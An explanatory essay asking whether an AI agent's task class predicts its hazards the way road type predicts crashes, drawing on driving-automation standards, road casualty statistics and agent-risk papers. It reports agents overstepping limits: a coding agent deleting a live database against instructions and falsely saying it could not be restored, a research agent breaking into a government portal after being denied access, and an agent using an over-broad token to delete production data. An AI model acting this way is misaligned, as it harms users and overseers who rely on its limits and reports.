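# Does an AI agent's task class predict its hazards the way road type does for vehicles?

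## What road type, task class and hazard profile mean

An automated vehicle may be approved to drive itself only on motorways. An AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to take actions toward a goal, may be approved by the company running it only for coding. Both limits confine the system to a named category of use. We can infer a good deal about driving conditions from the category "motorway", because motorways have no traffic lights, traffic on each carriageway runs one way, and pedestrians are rare. It is less obvious how much we can infer from the category "coding" about what can go wrong with an agent, and answering that requires distinguishing a few terms.

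The two approvals also differ in standing. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation centres on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026). No standard for agents is as settled. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) offers a model for authorising agent deployments and presents it as "an early contribution" to a future standard. For now, a coding-only approval is mostly the deployer's own decision.

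### The operational design domain

The operational design domain of an automated system is the set of conditions its developer designed it to operate in. The usual reference is SAE J3016, an engineering standard that the US Department of Transportation has adopted. It lists restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, along with "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". The OpenODD concept paper from ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle testing, reproduces this text. ISO's 2022 vocabulary of transport terms gives the example of a feature that drives only on fully access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and on well-maintained roads.

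Road type means a category of road, such as motorway or residential street, with its own layout, access rules and speeds. Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka (2018), in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, a report for the US road-safety regulator, sorted the attributes of an operational design domain into six groups: physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. Road type is listed first under physical infrastructure. One reason for including it is that a vehicle's location determines what it is likely to encounter. In their example, a pedestrian is likely at an intersection and rare on a freeway. Another reason is that road type is known before the trip starts, while traffic and weather change along the way.

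Road type alone does not fully describe a vehicle's operating conditions, though. Thorn and colleagues recount an exercise in California that tried to classify areas of operation as rural, urban or freeway. These categories proved too coarse, and the fuller operational design domain replaced them. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, add slope, glare, local signs, the customs by which drivers negotiate with each other, and the age of the map data. Knowing that a vehicle is on a motorway narrows its hazards a lot without describing them all, and a fair comparison should hold an agent's task class only to the same standard.

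An operational design domain states the conditions a vehicle is designed for, and the actual conditions may differ. ASAM calls the actual conditions the operational domain. A driver who walks along the hard shoulder after a breakdown is part of a motorway vehicle's operational domain, whether or not the vehicle's developer planned for him. The developer therefore needs to define the design domain sharply enough for the vehicle to detect that it has left it and fall back to something safe. *Defining the operating environment*, the University of York's guidance on safety assurance, adds that if a developer cannot show enough safety within the stated conditions, the developer may need to restrict them further.

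### Agents, tool calls and general-purpose tools

An agent here is a language model together with software that carries out the model's requests. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why a checkout page fails and repair it. The model outputs a request to run the program's tests. The software runs them and returns the output to the model, which then requests the contents of a file, a change to that file, and another test run. Each request to a tool, such as to run a command or query a database, is a tool call. The loop continues until the model produces an ordinary text reply. This description follows *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a paper on guardrails for agents, which also notes that the field has no standard definition of an agent.

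Tools differ greatly in what they allow an agent to do. In an example from the same paper, an airline's customer-support agent may have access only to reservation tools such as ticket lookup and refunds. It can refund the wrong passenger, but it cannot erase a file server because none of its tools does that. A general-purpose tool, such as a command line or browser, allows many kinds of action on many systems. A command line accepts typed instructions for a whole computer, so an agent can use it to list or delete files, install software, copy data to another machine or log in to a database.

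An agent sold for one kind of task can have tools that are useful for many others. Coding agents, for example, usually have a command line because programmers need one. The paper classifies Claude Code, which Anthropic sells mainly for programming, as a general-purpose agent because it can edit files, run commands and access the internet.

### One command under three labels

Task class is the kind of work someone gives an agent, such as coding or data analysis. Coding includes writing, testing and repairing software. In data analysis, as the survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) describes it, the agent loads and cleans data, selects models and draws charts. Action type is what an action does, such as read, write, delete, send or pay. Target system is the system or data an action affects, such as a disposable test environment or a live customer database, meaning one that real customers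 currently depend on.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to change how an online shop stores delivery addresses. Partway through, the agent runs the command `DROP TABLE customers` on the live database, which deletes the customer table and all its rows. The task class is coding, the action type is delete, and the target system is a live customer database. If the agent had been connected to a test copy instead, the task class, action type and command would all have been the same.

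An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only with great effort or expense. Whether the deletion in this example is irreversible depends on whether the shop kept a recent backup, which none of the three labels shows. Permissions are the technical limits on which tools, actions, systems and data an agent can use. A database account that could read the customer table but not delete it would have stopped the command, while the word "coding" on an approval form does not block any command by itself. AWS's security blog describes an agent's scope by the systems it can interact with, the operations it can perform and the resources it can modify. These are close to target system and action type, but the list does not include the task.

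### Hazard, risk and hazard profile

The vocabulary for harm comes from safety engineering. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper from the security firm Trail of Bits, objects that writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably, and she restores the distinction. A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. In the shop example, a connection setting that points to the wrong database is a hazard, and the lost customer records are the harm. Severity is how bad the harm is if it occurs. Likelihood is how probable it is that the hazard turns into harm, per task or per hour of use. Risk combines likelihood with severity, and Khlaaf uses the standard index for it, their product:

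risk = likelihood × severity

One of her examples is a language model whose output disproportionately harms or favours some groups. She rates the severity "critical" and the likelihood "occasional", a band from one in a thousand to one in ten. She acknowledges that nobody yet has a good method for estimating the likelihood. A machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn, so failure rates can't be worked out from the design as they might be for a mechanical part.

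The product of frequency and severity is useful for ranking hazards, but it doesn't distinguish frequent minor hazards from rare severe ones. A hypothetical hazard that occurs in one task in ten and takes ten minutes to repair averages one minute of repair per task. So does one that occurs once in ten thousand tasks and takes ten thousand minutes, or about a week, to repair. Few organisations would treat the two alike, and a small one might not survive the second.

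A hazard profile is the kinds of hazard met in a given setting, with how often each occurs and how severe its harm is. It helps to keep these parts separate, as in a table with a row for each hazard and columns for frequency and severity.

### The mix of hazards and the size of the harm

A label such as "motorway" or "coding" can help predict the mix of hazards, their severity, or both. Predicting the mix means narrowing the estimate of which hazards will occur and how often, while predicting severity means narrowing the estimate of how bad the outcome can be, where the worst outcome matters most. In both cases, the test is whether settings that share a label resemble each other more than settings that do not.

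A label may predict the mix of hazards well and their severity badly, or the reverse. Suppose two copies of the same coding agent do the same sort of work for an online shop and make the same mistakes at the same rates. Both sometimes write faulty code and, very occasionally, delete the wrong database table. One works in a disposable copy of the shop and the other on the live site. The label "coding" would then be an excellent guide to the mix of hazards, because the frequencies are identical. It would be nearly useless as a guide to severity, because a deletion that takes ten minutes to fix in the disposable copy would lose the customer records on the live site.

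The low-speed shuttles that ASAM mentions, which run on set urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, are the opposite case. The label "low-speed" is a poor guide to which hazards a shuttle will meet, and there could be many in a town centre, but the low speed does limit how hard the shuttle can hit anything. A vehicle's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a shuttle at 20 km/h has one thirty-sixth of the energy it would have at 120 km/h.

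The two kinds of prediction also serve different people. A test engineer needs the mix to know which situations to test. ASAM calls the operational design domain fundamental to safety evaluation because it determines the types of scenario a vehicle may encounter. Someone deciding whether an agent may run overnight without supervision cares more about the worst thing it could do. Road type helps predict both to some extent, since speed is part of what distinguishes one type of road from another. Anyone arguing that task class resembles road type would have to show that task class also helps predict both, or admit that the resemblance covers only the mix.

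### Proposals to give AI systems an operational design domain

Several authors have tried to extend the operational design domain from vehicles to AI systems in general, but they disagree about where the task belongs. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, makes the most enthusiastic but least specific proposal. It starts from a 2025 German rail specification and states a belief that the concept could serve every use of AI.

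Khlaaf's proposal is older and more detailed. She objects that auditors assess general-purpose models without saying where anyone will use them, which makes the number of possible risks unmanageable. She points out that a vehicle cleared for highways in clear weather is not thereby cleared for city streets, and that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs, never a "generic" vehicle. She wants a risk assessment for each intended use, but her categories only partly match task classes. They are application domain, users, vector (roughly, the part of the system through which harm arises), protected characteristics and assets. The application domains are sectors such as health, law and finance, and an agent could be coding in any of them. Assets, which include data and computing equipment, come closest to target system, and no category covers action type. Her sample entries also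 combine several categories. The entry for a skin-cancer classifier that fails on darker skin combines the health sector with training data and race, and the sector alone would probably not have revealed that hazard.

*Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) separates the task from the domain. A developer specifies the target function, or what the application should do, and then the operational design domain, or the range of inputs it permits. For an application that troubleshoots internet connections, a cake recipe is outside the domain. Someone who knows the task therefore still has to specify the domain. Experts traditionally do this by hand early in development, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the domain from data instead.

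*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) comes closest to supporting limits by task. It suggests that developers may have to argue safety for specific applications, because general-purpose systems have such a broad range of uses that a single safety case may not be feasible. This is the same as the York advice to narrow the conditions until the evidence is sufficient, but the paper does not establish that the conditions should be narrowed by application.

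*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is specifically about language-model agents. It defines the operational design domain as a certified set of states of the world with five dimensions: physical, perceptual, contextual, governance and social. A separate, earlier layer checks the user's request and can exclude some task types. Permitted actions and tools are also defined separately, in an "autonomy envelope" that the system can tighten as conditions worsen. The paper's running example is a care robot visiting patients' rooms, so the physical and perceptual dimensions are harder to apply to an agent that only edits files and queries databases. The separation of task types, operating conditions and permitted actions applies reasonably well to such an agent. Under this scheme, a company that had approved an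 agent for coding would still have to specify which actions and tools it may use, and in what circumstances.

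## How road type constrains the hazards a vehicle meets

Before any vehicle arrives on a road, lawmakers and engineers have largely settled who may use it, where streams of traffic meet, and how fast they move, so the type of road helps predict the crashes that happen on it. It predicts some kinds of crash much better than others, and road authorities publish enough detail to check which.

### From road design to crash

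Motorway law bans walking and cycling, so drivers usually don't meet pedestrians or cyclists there. The ban prevents collisions only by keeping these people away from cars, not by making drivers more attentive or helping them stop sooner. It fails whenever someone ignores it or has to get out of a broken-down car.

A central barrier works differently. Traffic in both directions still uses the motorway, but a driver who drifts out of the fast lane hits the barrier instead of an oncoming car. The benefit shows up in the energy of the crash. If two vehicles of mass m₁ and m₂ collide and stay together, the energy that goes into crushing metal and injuring people is

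E = ½ × m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × v²

where v is the speed at which the two approach each other, which can be very different from the speed of either. Two similar cars that meet head-on at 80 km/h each approach at 160 km/h. A car at 120 km/h that runs into the back of one at 100 km/h approaches at only 20 km/h. Since v is squared, the head-on crash releases 64 times as much energy, although the cars in the rear-end crash were both going faster.

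Motorway junction design removes another set of conflicts. At an ordinary crossroads, streams of traffic cut across each other, and a driver who turns across oncoming traffic has to judge a gap. On a motorway, crossing roads pass over or under the carriageway, and vehicles join from a slip road heading in the same direction as the traffic. Vehicles can still collide when joining, but they are moving at similar speeds and in similar directions, so their relative speed tends to be small.

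Engineers give a motorway gentle curves and long sight lines so that people can drive fast on it, but high speed makes the remaining crashes worse. A collision with the back of a stationary queue at 120 km/h releases 36 times as much energy as one with a speed difference of 20 km/h. Pedestrians are in further danger because they are much lighter than cars. A 75 kg pedestrian hit by a 1,500 kg car is thrown to about 95% of the car's speed, so the ban on walking matters most where traffic is fastest.

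### The lane-keeping regulation

UN Regulation No 157 writes most of these causes into law. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without a command from the driver. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

According to UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the regulation, a driver may activate the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and are designed with a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. The design must also prevent traffic from cutting across the vehicle's path.

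The regulation limits speed separately from road type. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a record of the regulation's versions, shows that the original version applied to highways at up to 60 km/h, and that Germany proposed 130 km/h in September 2020, before the regulation was in force. A series of amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h. The road conditions did not change, and they remain in the UNECE text of the fourth amendment. A car has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy at 130 km/h as at 60 km/h, so the higher limit made much more severe crashes possible on the same type of road.

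A 2025 supplement adds a condition that a road's layout alone cannot meet. It allows ordinary lane changes only on roads where the system can detect how fast another vehicle is approaching and handle that speed. It also bars heavy buses and lorries from changing lanes unless the lane they are entering has a speed limit for every category of vehicle. Parts of the German motorway network have no general speed limit, so a road can meet all the original conditions and still have a car approaching from behind at 200 km/h.

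*Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, reasonably sums up the permitted places as "motorway-type roads". The conditions themselves list road features, so a road called a motorway but without a central barrier would not qualify. The ALKS regulation also requires the system to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view, even though nobody is supposed to walk on these roads.

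### How two engineering standards use road type

ISO 34503, the 2023 standard for specifying an operational design domain, divides that domain into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as other traffic. Road type is one property of the drivable area, which is part of scenery. The types include motorways, distributor roads, minor roads, slip roads and shared spaces. A developer describes the road's lanes, edge, surface and junctions separately and lists the expected road users under dynamic elements, so writing "motorway" fills in only one entry.

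ISO 26262 is the functional-safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It has engineers take a malfunction, place it in a particular driving situation, and rate the combination on three scales:

- Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the vehicle is in that situation. E4 means more than a tenth of its operating time, and E1 means hardly ever.
- Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly the malfunction could hurt someone. S3 covers fatal injuries and those a person may not survive.
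- Controllability (C0 to C3) is how likely the driver or others are to prevent the harm. At C3, fewer than 90% of them could.

The three ratings determine how rigorous the engineering has to be, from level A up to level D. If none of them is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding them up. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, normal quality management is enough.

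Suppose a vehicle's brakes fail with a person in the road ahead. In a busy town centre, an engineer might rate exposure E4, severity S3 and controllability C3, which add up to 10, or level D. On a motorway, severity and controllability would be the same, but people on the carriageway are so rare that exposure might drop to E1, giving a total of 7, or level A. In this example, the ban on walking on motorways lowers the rating by three levels, entirely by reducing exposure, but does not remove the hazard from the list.

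If the car instead brakes hard for no reason, with traffic close behind, the rating on a motorway could be E4, S3 and C3, which gives level D. On a 30 km/h street the same fault might cause only light injuries (S1), which lowers the total to 8 and the level to B. These ratings are illustrative, but they show why engineers can't use one ranking of roads from safe to dangerous for every fault, since the motorway is safer for the first fault but more dangerous for this one.

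### Deaths and injuries per mile

Great Britain publishes casualty rates by road type. The 2024 figures below come from the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025), except for the last column, which is the report's deaths divided by its casualties. Casualties include deaths and injuries of every severity. The national number of deaths has changed little since. TRL (2026), a transport research company, gives 1,538 for 2025, 4% fewer than in 2024.

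| Road type | Deaths per billion vehicle miles | Casualties per billion vehicle miles | Deaths per 100 casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 1.3 | 72 | 1.8 |
| Rural roads | 6.3 | 287 | 2.2 |
| Urban roads | 4.7 | 675 | 0.7 |

Motorways have the lowest casualty and death rates per mile. Urban roads have the highest casualty rate, more than nine times that of motorways, and rural roads have the highest death rate, nearly five times that of motorways.

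The last column is less reliable than the others. Police learn of nearly every death, but the Department for Transport says that a considerable share of non-fatal casualties are never reported to them. On every type of road, the true chance that a casualty dies is therefore lower than the table shows. The rates also depend on which drivers and vehicles use each type of road. New drivers in old cars may well avoid motorways, for example, which could explain some of the motorways' good record.

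### The mix of crashes

Switzerland has unusually clear figures on types of crash. The *Strassenverkehrsunfall-Statistik* from ASTRA, the federal roads office, classifies every crash in 2025 that injured or killed someone. The table gives each type's share of those crashes. Some entries are calculated by subtracting one published total from another.

| Crash type | Motorways and expressways (1,616 crashes) | Rural roads (4,523) | Built-up areas (11,887) |
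|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 54% | 12% | 12% |
| Loss of control or single vehicle | 32% | 49% | 33% |
| Turning off or onto a road | 0.2% | 16% | 23% |
| Head-on | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Pedestrian | at most 0.6% | 2% | 15% |

The crash counts clearly reflect both the access rule and the junction design. Built-up areas had 1,799 pedestrian crashes, compared with at most nine on motorways. They also had 2,751 crashes involving vehicles turning off or onto a road, compared with four on motorways and expressways. Some of these turning conflicts probably move to the slip roads, where they would be recorded as lane-change or rear-end crashes. Overtaking and lane changes accounted for another 155 crashes on the motorway network.

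Rear-end crashes and loss of control together make up 87% of injury crashes on motorways, whereas the five most common types in built-up areas together make up only 83%. A test engineer who knows that a vehicle will stay on motorways can therefore cover most injury crashes by concentrating on two situations.

These figures are shares, so they don't mean that a motorway has more rear-end crashes per kilometre than a town. Rear-end crashes dominate on motorways partly because the design removes many other kinds of crash. Loss of control has almost the same share on motorways as in built-up areas. None of the design features above removes it, since a driver can leave the road without another vehicle being involved.

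The mix also depends on who is driving. ASTRA attributes 795 of the 1,616 crashes on the motorway network mainly to following too closely, momentary inattention or fatigue. An automated system doesn't get tired and can keep a fixed distance, so it might avoid many of these crashes but cause others, such as by braking for an obstacle that isn't there. Road type would still determine which other road users the system meets, but how it fails when it meets them depends on the system, so statistics about human drivers are a weak guide to those failures.

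### Fewer kinds of crash, but not always milder ones

A casualty on a British motorway is about two and a half times as likely to be fatal as one on an urban road. This fits the idea that motorway design leaves fewer conflicts but makes each one more severe.

The Swiss figures fit less well. Deaths made up about 0.8% of casualties both on motorways and in built-up areas, but serious injuries made up 7% on motorways and 18% in built-up areas, so injuries on motorways were generally less severe. The comparison is weak evidence because Swiss motorways had only 17 deaths that year and countries differ in how they record minor injuries. Still, it is enough to reject a simple rule that faster roads have worse crashes.

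One reason is that crash types differ so much in deadliness. Across all Swiss roads, head-on crashes killed 3.3 people per hundred injury crashes, compared with 2.1 for pedestrian crashes, 1.6 for loss of control and 0.4 for rear-end crashes. Motorways nearly eliminate head-on and pedestrian crashes, and the dominant type there is the rear-end crash. This narrow mix lowers severity while speed raises it, and either effect can be larger.

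Rural roads have high speeds without the protection of motorways. In 2025, Swiss roads with an 80 km/h limit, most of them rural, had 2.1 deaths per hundred injury crashes, compared with 1.7 on roads with a 120 km/h limit and 0.7 on those with a 50 km/h limit. In Germany, rural roads had 25% of injury crashes that year but about 56% of deaths, according to the Federal Ministry of Transport. In provisional 2025 figures from Transport Scotland's *Casualties by type of road*, roads with limits above 40 mph had 44% of casualties and 69% of deaths. The agency attributes the higher share of deaths at least partly to speed.

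Swiss expressways give a rough idea of what the central barrier contributes. Like motorways, they exclude pedestrians and cyclists, but many have no central barrier, and their general speed limit is 100 km/h instead of 120. In 2025, deaths and serious injuries made up 8% of casualties on motorways and 20% on expressways. The expressway figure is based on only 42 people, and the two kinds of road differ in other ways, but the direction of the gap is what one would expect if separating opposing traffic matters more than a modest cut in speed.

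### Exceptions, and differences within a road type

Hazards that motorways normally exclude, such as a person on the carriageway, are rare but tend to be severe. Switzerland had at most nine pedestrian crashes there in a year, but the number may not be zero, and a vehicle that couldn't recognise a pedestrian would be badly prepared for a breakdown ahead.

The barrier can't stop a wrong-way driver, who is already on the wrong side of it. Police in the Swiss canton of Bern counted one wrong-way crash on the canton's motorways and expressways in 2024 and one in 2025. Switzerland as a whole had 33 head-on crashes on these roads in 2025, though some must be ordinary head-on crashes on expressways without a barrier. Wrong-way crashes are rare, but the vehicles can approach each other at more than 200 km/h. This may well be the worst kind of motorway crash, and someone who looked only at the usual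 mix of crashes would miss it.

Roadworks temporarily change the road itself. Crews may close one carriageway and send both directions of traffic down the other, with only cones or a temporary barrier between them. The map still shows that stretch as a motorway, but it has lost the separate carriageways that helped make the label informative about hazards.

Roads of the same type also differ from place to place. Transport Scotland's *Reported collisions by road type and severity* shows that collision rates vary considerably between police areas, partly because the areas have different mixes of road. It also warns that new bypasses and heavy traffic flows can shift the figures for a road type without any change in the roads' safety. Even so, motorways have consistently lower collision rates than A-roads, the British class of main roads just below them.

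A-roads provide the most useful evidence on how well a road's class predicts its risk. National Highways' *NH Road Safety Performance Overview 2024* covers the motorways and major A-roads that this government-owned company runs in England. For every hundred million vehicle miles, 1.29 people died or were seriously injured on its motorways and 3.22 on its A-roads, a ratio of 2.5. A-roads include both single carriageways and dual carriageways, which separate the two directions of traffic. A person's risk of death or serious injury was also two and a half times as high on the single carriageways as on an equivalent journey by dual carriageway, so the difference between these two kinds of A-road is as large as the difference between A-roads and motorways.

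"Motorway" predicts hazards well because nearly every motorway has the same access rule and the same kinds of barrier and junction. "A-road" is a poorer predictor because the class includes roads with and without the most important of these features. Road type therefore predicts the mix of hazards well, at least for the best-defined types, but predicts severity only moderately, because speed and layout have opposing effects on it. For a task class to predict hazards as well as road type does, agents with the same label would have to share a constraint as firm as a barrier, and the nearest equivalent is their permissions.

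## The argument that a task label says little about consequence

A coding agent has nothing like a motorway's central barrier unless somebody gives it one. Its approval only names a kind of work. The case against using that name to judge how much harm the agent could do has three premises:

1. Harm comes from what an action does to a system.
2. One task class contains actions whose consequences differ by orders of magnitude.
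3. The task class doesn't settle which of these actions the agent will take, because general-purpose tools allow nearly all of them.

The conclusion is that task class is a weak guide to consequence. This concerns severity more than the mix of hazards.

Stein (2026) makes nearly this argument in *How are AI agents used?*. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, classified 177,436 publicly available tools and argues that tools define what actions an agent can take. In Stein's view, the language model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful actions. Stein attributes past incidents, in which agents deleted live databases and exposed patient records, to tools that allowed irreversible actions. Such tools can only be part of the explanation, since many agents have them and never delete anything important.

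Stein also supports the third premise by contrasting two tools. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, while a browser can download either a file the user needs or malware. But Stein still includes task domain as one of five attributes that affect risk, because a tool for submitting feedback has lower stakes than a tool for trading cryptocurrency.

NIST, the US standards agency, made a related point in August 2025. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* reports on a workshop where about 140 experts discussed how to classify agents' tools. They suggested seven approaches, based on factors such as what action a tool enables, whether it can write as well as read, and whether its effects are reversible. None of the seven was based on the kind of work an agent does, but that is weak evidence because the experts were classifying tools. NIST's remark that a risk-based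 classification "will depend on deployment conditions" is more relevant. In its table of example systems, the entry for coding is a "coding agent in a trusted repository", so NIST needed to specify the environment as well as the task to place the agent.

### From a code comment to a customer database

Ranking the actions within a task class from trivial to disastrous is the easiest way to see the second premise. The hypothetical examples below come from the same kind of online shop as before. The last column gives a rough guess at the work needed to undo each action.

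| Task class | Action | Target system | Work to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Edit a comment, which is a note in the code that the computer ignores | A source file | About a minute |
| Coding | Get the delivery-charge formula wrong | A test copy of the shop | Minutes |
| Coding | Get the same formula wrong | The live shop | Days of refunds |
| Coding | Delete the customer database | The live shop | Hours with a good backup, and months or longer without one |
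| Data analysis | Average a column | The analyst's own copy | None |
| Data analysis | Drop rows with missing values | The analyst's own copy | Minutes to reload the file |
| Data analysis | Overwrite a table | A table that several departments share | Days to find and correct every report that used it |
| Data analysis | Send personal records to an outsider | Customer records | Nobody can undo it |

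If rebuilding the customer database by hand takes 1,000 hours, it takes 60,000 times as long as restoring the comment. The two delivery-charge rows differ only in their target system.

The coding examples escalate to deleted data, and the analysis examples to leaked data. A backup can restore deleted data but can't undo a leak. Agents in either task class could cause either harm, though. A coding agent that can read the customer database could send the records out, and an analysis agent that can write to it could delete them. With the same access, the two agents have roughly the same worst case.

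### A coding agent deletes a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts.

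The agent was doing a coding task when it deleted a live database. The loss was smaller than it first appeared. The agent had told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the database, but he tried a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved version, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the data were real but the application was only a demo, and that Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work. Even with a working backup, that is 6,000 times the minute it takes to restore a comment.

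Most of the public detail comes from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive responded by announcing that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones. Until then, Replit had used a single database for previewing, testing and running an application, so there was no test database to confine the agent to. Lemkin's ban on changes was also only an instruction, and he later complained that he had no way to enforce it.

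### A search for spending figures ends in a breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was assigned to research public spending on medicine in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

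Researchers normally use this portal to look up aggregate figures. The agent also began by looking up such figures, but broke in after the portal denied it access to certain information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without an account or password, it got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It then read parts of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file.

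The task was research close to data analysis, but the agent gained unauthorised access to a government statistics server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted data. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Most of the known impact came from the work of responding, which included a taskforce and a forensic investigation.

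The incident happened during "internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and the agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI usually puts on its public models. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same. The request was ordinary, though, since analysts often look up health spending. Marles also said that the agent's use of three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". That may be generous, since one of them belonged to the institute where the agent had tried to get non-public data. Still, the same research task evidently produced both routine lookups and a break-in.

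Few people would list breaking into a server as part of data analysis, so the incident is good evidence that a task class doesn't determine which actions an agent takes. It is weaker evidence that consequences vary widely within a class, because the portal held no individual patient data and the harm was small. The same intrusion into a server full of patient records could have been among the worst outcomes for data analysis.

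### Harm through advice

An agent can cause harm without touching a system. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an agent at Meta gave an employee inaccurate advice, and for almost two hours other employees had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. An expert quoted in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* said the agent needed only a person who trusted its output, not privileged access.

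The first premise still fits this case if it covers actions that people take on an agent's advice, since the harm at Meta came from a change to who could see which data. But this amendment makes it harder to justify looking at an agent's tools instead of its task, because we may learn very little from an advisory agent's tools about the damage its advice could do. Stein accepts that an agent with only reasoning tools can deceive users even though it can't act itself.

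Data analysis often produces a number that someone else will rely on, so an agent can cause harm without changing any data. Suppose an agent with read-only access miscalculates the profits of a shop's branches, and the owner closes the wrong one. Knowing that the agent's task was to advise on closures would have been a better guide to the stakes than knowing only that it could read a sales table.

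### Spread within a class and differences between classes

Classes can differ greatly even when outcomes vary widely within each one. Crashes on both motorways and urban roads range from scrapes to fatal pile-ups, but urban roads have a much higher casualty rate, so road type is still useful.

A small calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose there are two equally common task classes. In both, a task normally causes one minute of repair work and occasionally causes 10,000 minutes. The severe outcome occurs in one task in a thousand in class A, and in one task in ten thousand in class B. The average repair work per task is then

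- class A: 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 11 minutes
- class B: 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 10,000 ≈ 2 minutes

Class A is more than five times as costly on average, even though the two classes have exactly the same ladder. We can compare this with how much of the variation between individual tasks the label explains. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between the class averages + average variance within the classes

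Here the variance between the two classes is about 20 and the variance within them is about 55,000, so the label accounts for less than 0.04% of the total. Almost all the variation is between ordinary tasks and disasters in the same class. The label is therefore a very poor predictor of which task will go wrong, but an insurer who ignored it would badly misprice both classes.

I think this objection succeeds against the argument as stated. The second premise doesn't imply that task class is a weak guide to average harm. To establish that, one would also need usage data showing that severe outcomes occur about equally often in each class.

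The argument is stronger for the worst case. Someone who wants to leave an agent running overnight has to plan for the same 10,000-minute loss in class A as in class B, although that loss is ten times less likely in B. A low speed limit restricts how hard a law-abiding vehicle can hit anything, but labelling a task "coding" doesn't restrict how many records an agent can delete. Road type is still an imperfect guide to the worst case, as wrong-way crashes show.

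### What a task makes routine

The third premise's inference from what an agent's tools allow to what the agent will do is rather hasty. A coding agent mostly reads files, edits them and runs tests, and it seldom has reason to pay an invoice. Its browser might be able to reach a bank's website, but an agent asked to repair a checkout page is unlikely to go there. If the task makes some actions routine and others rare, the task class helps predict hazards, just as knowing that a road is a freeway helps predict whether there will be pedestrians.

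That correction is fair, but it is of limited help with severe harm, because some routine actions become dangerous when the target changes. Developers often delete and rebuild test databases as a normal part of coding. Lemkin found that Replit couldn't guarantee that running a unit test, a routine check on a small piece of code, wouldn't delete a database. Knowing that an agent would run tests would not have reassured anyone whose test database was also the live one.

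Hazards are also rare for different reasons on roads and in agents' work. Pedestrians are rare on motorways because the law keeps them off, whatever the vehicle does. An agent that can delete a live database usually leaves it alone because its model doesn't request the deletion, and this can change when something blocks the task. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, was working in a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of a live system. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes how the agent hit a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it without help. It used an access token that PocketOS had intended for a limited purpose but that carried broad permissions with the company's hosting provider.

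A single request then deleted a storage volume, including the live database and the backups stored alongside it. Rental firms were missing bookings for hours, and some couldn't find records for people who had arrived to collect a car, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. In both this incident and the Medicare one, the agent took the unusual action after meeting an obstacle. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they suggest that the actions a task normally involves may be a poor guide to what an agent does when its usual approach fails.

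Accidental deletion also happens outside coding. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, lists a February 2026 incident in which an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety researcher at Meta. Classifying the agent's task as email would not have ruled out a hazard that one might associate with database work.

What counts as routine can also change while the label stays the same. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* observes that an agent with read-only access to a company's data warehouse last year may now be able to write to it. The company might have called it a data-analysis agent throughout, even though it can now overwrite a shared table. The point is sound, although Snowflake sells data warehousing and so has a commercial interest in making it.

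### Whether finer labels would help

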